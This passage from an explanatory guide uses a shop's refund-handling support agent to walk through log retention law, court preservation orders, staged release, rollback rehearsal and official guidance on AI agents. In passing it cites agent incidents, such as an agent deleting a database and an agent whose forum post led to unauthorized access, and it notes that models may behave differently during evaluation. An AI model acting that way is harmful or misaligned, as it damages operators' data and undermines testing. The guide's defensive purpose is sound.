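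If the shop built an agent to screen job applicants, it would be both provider and deployer, and would have to keep the logs for at least six months. But if a rejected applicant had a year to bring a discrimination claim, a period that "suits the purpose" would probably be longer than a year.

### Storage limitation under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to a shop that sells to people in the EU, whether or not its agent is high-risk. Under Article 5, an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form for only as long as its purposes require. This principle, called storage limitation, sets no number of days, so the shop has to state a purpose for each kind of record and work out the period from that. Possible future use is too broad a purpose because it would justify keeping anything.

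The two laws conflict less than they seem to. A legal duty to keep a log is normally a good reason to keep personal data in it, and the AI Act's minimum retention period doesn't apply where data protection law requires something else. Deciding what to put in the log is harder. The shop could keep a record, for six months or more, that the recruitment agent rejected application 212 under rule 4. It could delete a separate copy of the CV as soon as nobody needed it for an appeal or claim.

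Customers can also ask the shop to erase their data, and the shop normally has a month to respond. If the customer with the broken kettle asks, the shop should delete her messages from its traces unless it still has a good reason to keep them. It can keep the refund entry if tax law requires it or the shop needs it for a legal claim. To handle her request, the shop has to be able to find her records, including those where a code has replaced her name.

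### Whether hashes and pseudonyms are personal data

The shop's audit records identify a customer by a keyed hash such as c-9f41. These records are still personal data for the shop, so storage limitation and the right to erasure apply. The GDPR calls the technique pseudonymisation, which means that nobody can link the data to a person without additional information kept separately. The shop holds that information (the hashing key and the customer list), so it can identify the customer.

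The answer can differ for someone else holding the same data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data isn't personal data for every holder in every case. Its status depends on whether the holder has, and is reasonably likely to use, a means of identifying the person. If the shop's outside accountant received only the latest hash of the chain, she couldn't identify anyone from it. If she received the records and also had the payment company's list, a $500 refund at 14:06 on 4 December would probably match a single named entry on that list.

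Destroying the hashing key wouldn't make the shop's own records anonymous either, because the order number, time and amount would still identify one customer. The shop would have to remove those details or make them less precise, and then the record would no longer prove who approved which refund. Treating approval records as personal data and justifying the years they are kept is more honest than calling them anonymous.

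Once every copy of a long complaint is gone, its hash reveals almost nothing by itself, because nobody could practically guess the whole text. Totals such as refunds per hour are usually anonymous too, but a total of one can identify someone if it appears with an unusual amount.

### Rules for particular industries

Several industries have longer minimum retention periods. Each covers only certain records held by certain organisations, though people sometimes quote them as rules for all logs.

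| Rule | Whom it binds | Which records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard | Businesses that store, process or transmit card data, or can affect its security | Audit logs of the systems within the standard's scope | 12 months, with the latest three immediately available |
| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors that handle electronic health information | Written security policies, and written records of the actions and assessments that the rule requires | Six years from creation or from when the document was last in effect |
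| SEC Rule 17a-4 (US) | Securities brokers and dealers | Business communications and order records | Three years, the first two easily accessible |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 (US) | Securities brokers and dealers | Ledgers and certain other core account records | Six years, the first two easily accessible |

PCI DSS is a contractual standard, not a law. If the payment company handles all the card numbers, most of the shop's agent logs may be outside its scope, though the shop should confirm this with that company. The HIPAA rule requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems with health data. Its six-year retention period applies to documentation, and it doesn't explicitly require hospitals to keep every access log or chatbot transcript that long. Many hospitals keep access logs for six years anyway, and state laws set separate periods for medical records.

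One agent run can produce records that fall under different retention rules. Suppose a broker's agent emails a client about a trade. The email is a business communication, so the broker has to keep it for three years. The run's debugging trace doesn't need to be kept that long just because it came from the same agent. But if the trace contains the only copy of the email, deleting the trace after 30 days would break the rule. The broker should save the email in its proper archive and let the trace expire.

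### A schedule for the support agent

None of these rules gives the shop a ready-made schedule, so the periods below are reasonable choices for this example. The shop should check them against the law where it operates. The table lists the complaint behind a refund separately from other prompts because staff need it for longer.

| Record | Purpose | Period | Who can read it | How the shop deletes it | Owner |
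|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Fixing faults | 30 days | Developer | Automatic expiry in the trace store | Developer |
| Complaint and courier's report behind a refund | Checking refunds, answering disputes | 180 days | Support staff | Destroy the encryption key | Support manager |
| Tool arguments | Reconstructing what the agent requested | 180 days | Developer, for a named investigation | Destroy the encryption key | Developer |
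| Approvals and refund results | Proving who authorized a payment | Seven years, if the accountant agrees | Accountant and shop owner | Delete one year's records together | Shop owner |
| Security events, such as refused calls and revoked keys | Investigating attacks discovered late | One year | Developer and shop owner | Delete one month's records together | Developer |
| Aggregate metrics | Baselines for alerts | 25 months | All staff | Automatic expiry | Support manager |

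The 180 days cover the four months that slow fraud might take to appear, plus two months to investigate it. They should also outlast most card disputes, which customers often have up to about 120 days to start. Keeping the metrics for 25 months lets staff compare this December with the previous two. The seven-year period is an assumption about tax rules, which vary by country. At 40 refunds a day, seven years of records comes to about 102,000 short entries with no customer messages.

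The shop should use a separate hash chain for each retention period, because deleting records from the middle of a chain breaks it. If security events kept for one year shared a chain with approvals kept for seven, deleting the events would leave gaps between the approvals. When the shop deletes the oldest records in a chain, an auditor can still verify the rest as long as the shop keeps the last deleted record's hash as the new starting value.

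A program can apply the schedule each night:

1. It finds the records whose period has ended.
2. It skips any that are under a legal hold.
3. It deletes the rest, or destroys their encryption keys, and sends a deletion request to any outside service with a copy.
4. It logs the kind of record, the number deleted and the date, without their contents.

This program needs its own account because the refund service's account can't delete audit records. It normally deletes about 2,400 sets of tool arguments a night, so it should stop and alert the developer if it finds more than 5,000 to delete. Without this limit, a wrong date in one setting could erase the whole store. Once a month, the developer should try to open ten records that should have been deleted.

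Some cloud storage can lock a record so that nobody, including the account's owner, can delete it before a set date. This protects approval records from a dishonest employee, but it would be a mistake for prompts, because the shop couldn't erase a customer's messages at her request or remove a password pasted into a ticket.

Agents with long-term memory need another row in the schedule. If the support agent saved a note that a customer prefers replacements to refunds, deleting the conversation would leave the note in place. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness must keep a conversation for as long as any memory that came from it, so that an investigator can trace the memory to its source. The harness would therefore have to keep the conversation forever if the note had no expiry date, so the shop should give each note one and delete the note and its source together. Customer data can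 also outlast a deleted ticket if developers have copied the ticket into a test set. They can avoid this by replacing the customer's details with invented ones.

### Copies at model providers and tracing services

The schedule deletes the shop's copies, but the model's supplier may have others. The supplier receives the kettle complaint with each of the seven model requests. If it kept everything for 30 days, it would have about 84,000 of the shop's requests at any time.

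By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer in some cases, such as when the law requires it. Some API features separately store what OpenAI calls application state, such as saved conversations. Developers who use these features can't assume that this data is deleted after 30 days.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it doesn't retain their prompts or responses after processing a request. But it can make a model ineligible for particular customers, some features still store data to work, and OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review.

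Providers keep logs partly for safety, because some misuse is visible only across several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic required 30-day retention from business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI was testing an alternative called Private Safety Processing, designed to look for patterns across related requests and send the company only a narrow safety signal. The shop's agent runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which Axios didn't name, so the shop has to check the terms for that model and should check again whenever it switches models.

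Tracing services, which store and display agent runs for developers, add another copy. How long they keep data depends on the plan and changes often. In 2025, the tracing service LangSmith offered 14 days for basic traces and 400 days for extended ones. If the shop chose the longer option, a customer's messages would be kept for more than a year past its own 30-day limit. The shop should set the service's retention period to match its own, send it only redacted text, and list every outside copy with its period, because a ticket isn't gone until the last copy is deleted.

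### The OpenAI preservation order

A court can override these periods. In their copyright case against OpenAI, the New York Times and other news publishers wanted the company's output logs as possible evidence that its models reproduced their articles. At a hearing in January 2025, the magistrate judge refused their request that OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise conversations users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

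The publishers tried again, arguing that OpenAI was deleting a significant number of conversations. OpenAI still hadn't told the court whether it would set the deleted data aside without an order. On 13 May, Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI*, ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate, from then on, all output logs it would otherwise delete. This applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Willison noted that the order also covered API outputs for paying customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. OpenAI said API customers with Zero Data Retention weren't affected.

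Even if a company using the ordinary API in those months had followed its own 30-day deletion schedule and told its customers that their messages were gone, OpenAI would still have had copies of the model's replies because of a lawsuit that didn't involve the company.

The duty to save new logs lasted about four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, ended it as of 26 September with both sides' agreement. OpenAI still had to preserve the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to dozens of web domains that the publishers had listed, wherever the requests came from.

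OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), updated on 22 October, confirms that the general duty had ended but says the Times was still demanding a set of user data from April to September 2025. The range probably starts in April because logs up to 30 days old still existed when the order arrived in May.

### A legal hold at the shop

The shop could face a much smaller hold. Suppose the customer with the broken coffee machine claims that her $500 refund of 4 December never arrived, and her lawyer writes to the shop in March. The prompts from her ticket expired on 3 January, and US courts generally accept routine deletion that happened before anyone expected a dispute. The tool arguments are due for deletion on 2 June. If the shop lets the nightly program delete them after receiving the letter, a court could penalise it, because US federal rules require reasonable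 steps to preserve electronic evidence once a party anticipates a lawsuit.

The shop owner should place a hold on that order, its run and its approval record, and leave the other 400 tickets a day on their normal schedule. Pausing all deletion would be simpler but would keep about 12,000 unrelated tickets for each month of the dispute. The hold needs a written reason, a start date, a list of the records and the name of the person who may lift it. The owner should also ask the payment company and the tracing service to preserve their copies, which may expire sooner than the shop's. When the dispute ends and the owner lifts the hold, the nightly program deletes any records past their deletion date.

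## Deciding that an agent may go live

The retention schedule completes the shop's plan for its controls, but nobody has decided yet whether the agent may handle real customers. To release ordinary software, companies test the new version, give it to a few users, watch the logs and bring back the old version if something breaks. Builders disagree about whether that is enough for an agent.

### Whether ordinary software practice is enough

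The argument for applying ordinary software practice to agents is that they need the same things as a payroll program: their own identity, limited permissions, logs and a way to restore the previous version. The six national cyber agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advise organisations to secure them within existing frameworks. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) cites an analysis of 705 failures reported by users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models, which traced 45.7% to the surrounding environment and infrastructure. The analysis covered single models rather than agents, but the PocketOS deletion fits the pattern, since a carelessly written script with the same token could have deleted the same database.

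The opposing case is that agents break assumptions that ordinary practice depends on. Programmers expect a program to give the same result for the same input, to follow only the paths they wrote, and not to treat a customer's data as instructions. The six agencies accept part of this argument too, warning that identical prompts can lead to different actions and that agents are harder to secure than traditional systems.

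*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) argues that conventional governance is not enough for agents. It cites a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked agents in a live laboratory and documented eleven failures, including loops that lasted nine days and the disclosure of 124 email records. These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because an ordinary budget would have ended the loops and an equally ordinary ownership check would probably have prevented the disclosure.

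### How companies run the agents they deploy

The best evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. Of the surveyed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox with strict automatic tests.

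These companies kept the agent's routes predictable by giving it few to choose from. Their experience supports ordinary practice mainly for agents built to resemble ordinary programs. It is much weaker evidence for applying that practice to an agent that works alone for hours.

The assumption of fixed behaviour was less reliable. New models could break existing workflows, so some teams kept an older model running alongside its replacement. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers, and 74% of the surveyed builders who described their methods relied on people to check the output. The separation of instructions from data got the least testing. Teams told the researchers that they put quality ahead of security, and 52% of the agents served the company's employees, who have less reason than strangers to attack an agent.

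Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through their own networks and industry events, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for all agents. The teams also used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, which newer models have since surpassed.

Newer surveys suggest that companies are still cautious. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) cites a 2026 survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. In that survey, people verified 69% of agents' decisions, and about half of large companies' agent projects were still trials. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that companies give customer-facing agents narrow jobs and strict limits. But only 38% of organisations in a March survey monitored prompts, tool calls and outputs end to end, according to *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026).

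The shop's agent makes six tool calls per ticket, which is typical, but it is riskier than most of the agents in these studies because it serves the public and nobody reviews 38 of its 40 daily refunds.

Ordinary software practice supplies nearly all the controls the shop needs, but the usual release test is too weak for an agent. A payroll program that calculates a salary correctly today will normally do so next month. An agent is less predictable, so the shop has to run it many times on the same kinds of ticket, count the mistakes, and count again when the model changes. An agent that passes these tests may still be vulnerable to prompt injection, so its permissions have to stay narrow as well.

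### Lyft's polite customers

The ride-hailing company Lyft tested its support agents with a simulator. One language model played a customer with a problem, an account history and a personality, while the agent tried to help. Code then checked whether the agent had made the expected tool calls, and another model graded the parts that needed judgment. Ung and Sharma (2026) report a score above 90% in the first test in *Build Evals That Actually Matter*.

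*Production is the New Prototype* (2026), DeVries's notes from a conference where Ung spoke, reports that live performance was poor. ZenML's *Building Production-Scale AI Agent Evaluation Systems for Customer Care* (2024) also reports that the 90% didn't carry over to live use. Neither account gives a live figure from Lyft, so the size of the drop is unknown.

Lyft blamed the simulated customers, which were played by a language model. Developers train such models to be helpful, so the simulated customers described their problems patiently and in full, whereas real riders were impatient and often answered in one or two words. Lyft retrained the customer model on real riders' messages and added characters such as the "Bypasser", who immediately demands to speak to a human. The agent's scores then fell, which is consistent with the earlier customers' politeness having inflated them.

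The shop's developer could easily make the same mistake. Her invented customer writes that the kettle from order 7731 arrived with a cracked base, whereas a real customer who has bought two kettles just writes "kettle broken". Old tickets would give her realistic wording, but they don't contain answers to questions that staff never asked. When the agent asks such questions, she needs a simulated customer to answer them, based on how the shop's customers write.

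Offline tests can predict live results when the simulation is realistic. The delivery company DoorDash built its simulator from real support transcripts. One set of changes cut the chatbot's invented statements by 90% in simulation, and DoorDash says the improvement carried over to live traffic. This is one company's result, but it suggests that Lyft's problem was the simulated customers rather than simulation itself.

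A test also needs enough cases. In Sharma's example, two versions score 84% and 88% on 50 conversations, a difference of only two conversations, which could easily be luck. He suggests checking a model that grades conversations against about 100 that people have marked as passes or failures.

The test cases should include accidental failures as well as attacks. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares 487 publicly disclosed events with InjecAgent, a security benchmark. All 1,054 of the benchmark's cases involve an attacker, but the registry contains 92 safety failures with no attacker. A shop that tested its agent only on hostile tickets could miss that it sometimes refunds the wrong kettle by mistake.

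Even a thorough test may overstate how well the agent will perform in production. The six agencies warn that models may behave differently during an evaluation, which is another reason to collect evidence from live work before taking people out of the process.

### Releasing the agent in stages

The shop can widen the agent's authority step by step. Langfuse, which makes tools for monitoring agents, outlines a similar path for support agents that starts with offline tests, moves to drafts that staff edit, and ends with direct contact with customers. The numbers below are illustrative.

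| Stage | What the agent may do | Most it can pay out in a day | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs | Handle old tickets in the test system | Nothing | 300 past refund requests, with no refund on a stranger's order and no successful planted attack |
| Read-only | Read live tickets, draft replies and propose refunds, which staff send and pay themselves | Nothing | Two weeks in which it makes no more mistakes than staff do, and staff change few drafts |
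| Approved writes | Send replies and issue refunds after staff approve each one | Whatever staff wrongly approve | Two weeks in which every payment matches an approval, and staff refuse the fake requests |
| Limited unattended writes | Send replies and issue refunds of up to $30 during working hours | $300 | Four weeks in which staff check every refund and a sample of replies the next morning and find no serious mistake |
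| Normal limits | Issue refunds of up to $100 unattended | $2,000 | Continued checks; no condition for withdrawal met |

Two weeks of read-only work would produce about 400 proposed refunds. Even if all 400 were right, the true error rate could be as high as 0.75%, at 95% confidence. At 38 unattended refunds a day, that rate would mean a wrong refund every three or four days. The low limits in the fourth stage keep such mistakes cheap while the shop collects more evidence.

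Requiring zero mistakes of every kind would be too strict, because staff make mistakes too. The shop should have a second person check a sample of staff refunds, then compare the staff's error rate with the agent's. Only 39% of the teams that Pan's group surveyed compared their agent with existing software or people. The standard should be zero for refunds on a stranger's order, because code should make them impossible and a single case means a control has failed.

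Duke University's health system has a tool that searches patient records, and it widens access to the tool's reusable tasks in stages. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports that clinicians can create tasks for themselves if they review each result. Staff must evaluate at least 30 runs of a task before a group of about 6 to 20 people may use it. A task open to everyone eligible also gets continuing automated checks. Nobody has independently validated these thresholds. Thirty flawless runs would be compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5%. That rate may be tolerable when a clinician reads the answer, but at the shop it would mean three or four wrong refunds a day.

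Read-only access doesn't make an agent harmless, because people act on what it writes. *Governing at Machine Speed* describes an agent at Meta that posted unsolicited advice on an internal forum in March 2026, which indirectly led to engineers gaining access to systems they weren't allowed to see. At the shop, a tired employee might send out the agent's draft with another customer's address in it.

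The approved stage tests parts that drafts never use, such as the broker, the approval record and the idempotency key. Its approvals are weaker evidence of the agent's judgment, because reviewing 40 refunds a day could cause approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approvals based on demonstrated performance. The shop should measure that performance by checking refunds the next day, not by the approval rate.

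Each stage also needs an end date. DeVries quotes a MongoDB executive who complained about companies that spent two years building trial versions and called it strategy. If the agent hasn't passed a stage after twice the planned time, the owner should fix the agent, give it a narrower job or drop it.

### What the release decision records

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) points out that tests measure how an agent behaves but don't establish whether the evidence is enough to deploy it for a defined job. Someone has to make that judgment and write it down.

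| Item | The shop's entry for limited unattended writes |
|---|---|
| Owner | The shop's owner, with the support manager as deputy |
| Permitted actions | Look up this customer's records, order and delivery; read the refund rules; refund up to $30 to the original card; reply to this customer. Nothing else |
| Evidence for controls | Date and result of each test, and who ran it |
| Stop and restore | Time taken in the latest rehearsal of each |
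| Conditions for withdrawal | The events that send the agent back a stage or switch it off |
| Versions and expiry | The exact model, prompt, tools and harness; a new decision is due in six months |

The owner should be someone who bears the loss and has the power to stop the agent. The developer is a poor choice because she would be judging her own work. Ung and Sharma list the lack of an owner as one reason test scores change nothing, since nobody has the job of fixing a decline. *AURA*, by Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky at Disney (2026), describes agents that diagnose faults in streaming recommendations and propose code changes. The agents have read-only access to production data, and a named engineer must promote each change.

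Staff outside engineering should help write the tests for the rules they understand best. DeVries reports that compliance staff at the financial company Chime now write tests with the engineers. Previously, the compliance staff explained the rules at the start and could block the release at the end, which sent the team back to the beginning.

A control counts as working only after someone has tried to get past it. In the test system, the shop could:

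- request a refund on a stranger's order, which the refund service should refuse;
- request $101 without an approval, which should wait and pay nothing;
- request 15 small refunds at once, of which ten should go through;
- cut the connection after a refund but before its confirmation, then retry, which should pay the customer once;
- repeat the out-of-hours test alert.

As in the broker test, each request that should fail needs a matching one that should succeed.

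The conditions for withdrawing the agent should be specific enough that nobody has to argue about them during an incident. One refund to the wrong customer, or one unapproved refund above $100, should switch the agent off. Three mistaken refunds in a week could send it back to approved writes. Any member of the support staff should be able to pause the agent, but only the owner should be able to restart it, because a needless pause does far less harm than a mistaken restart.

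### Rehearsing the stop and the restore

The support manager should rehearse a stop by pausing the agent during a busy hour. She then checks that no new refunds go out, that staff can find the half-finished tickets, and that the service resolves any refund still marked Prepared. The developer should also restart the server while the agent is working on a ticket. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines how ordinary restarts, replacements and shutdowns can conflict with what a correctly working agent needs, such as stored state.

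Restoring the previous prompt and model brings back the agent's old behaviour but doesn't recover lost money or data. The shop needs backups to recover data, and having them doesn't prove that they work.

The newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a Swedish television company's finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, in October 2026. Citing the newspaper, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026) put the loss at hundreds of days of work. According to Gil's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (2026), the claim about AI came from unnamed sources.

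The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that human error, not AI, had caused the deletion. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's programme director said a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved from November into 2027. The case shows how an unusable backup makes a deletion worse, whether or not an agent is responsible, but it shouldn't be counted as an agent failure. If the fault existed before the deletion, a practice restore could have revealed it while the edit was still safe.

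The shop should restore last night's backup to a separate machine with no access to the payment service. Someone then compares the order count and refund total with the live system and opens ten orders at random. The restore time also matters, because if it takes six hours, staff need a way to handle about 300 tickets without the database.

### Changes that need a new review

A release decision covers only the version of the agent that the shop tested. An agent can change even when its code stays the same, because a supplier updates the model or someone edits a tool's description. The shop should request an exact model version where the supplier offers one, and repeat part of the staged release after each of these changes.

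| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Different decisions on the same tickets | Recorded tickets, then several days of read-only work |
| Edited prompt or tool description | A fix for one kind of ticket breaks another | Recorded tickets |
| New tool that only reads | The model picks the wrong tool | Recorded tickets |
| New tool that changes something | An action that nobody has tested | Every stage, for that tool |
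| Higher limit or new group of customers | Larger losses or unfamiliar requests | The owner's decision, after checks on recent work |

Even harmless tools are worth testing. DeVries describes how the software company monday.com gave its agents more than 20 tools for each product area. The extra material confused the model and raised costs, so the company rebuilt the system to show the agent only the tools relevant to its current work.

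To test a prompt change, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same 300 tickets and read only those where the decisions differ. She should also run the old version twice. If those two runs differ on ten tickets, then 12 differences between the old and new versions are probably mostly chance. The Duke team similarly uses its logs to reassess tasks after a model change and to find users a defect may have affected.

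### What official guidance asks

NIST is adapting its existing catalogue of security controls to AI through proposed "overlays", which select and adjust controls for particular kinds of system, including agents (Waters, 2025, *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*). According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST was also asking healthcare, finance and education organisations in early 2026 about the obstacles to deploying agents.

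Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote a framework specifically for agents, announced in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of new model AI governance framework for agentic AI* summarises its advice to test the whole workflow before launch, including whether the controls work, and then release the agent gradually. The six cyber agencies published their guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026). They suggest checking designs against the threat lists of OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security.

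| Source | What it asks of a company deploying an agent | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's planned overlays | Apply established security controls, adjusted for AI | Voluntary for private companies; the underlying controls bind US federal agencies |
| IMDA's framework | Test the agent and its controls, then limit the first users or features | Voluntary |
| Six cyber agencies | Assign ownership of the risk, widen access in phases, test incident response and use agents only for low-risk tasks | Voluntary |
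| OWASP | Compare the design with known threats | Voluntary |
| EU data protection law | Protect personal data and limit how long the company keeps it | Binding if the shop sells to people in the EU |
| EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Keep logs and provide human oversight, among other duties | Binding on those systems from December 2027 at the earliest |

A large customer or an insurer may write voluntary guidance into a contract, which makes it binding on the company that signs. Ignoring IMDA's framework isn't an offence in itself, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as the law firm Bird & Bird (2026) explains.

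The guidance also differs on how much the shop may let the agent do alone. IMDA's approach would let the shop try unattended refunds with a few customers first. The six agencies' limit to low-risk tasks would probably allow less, perhaps only drafts for staff to send. An owner who allows more than that should record the most the agent could lose in a day and why the shop can afford the loss.
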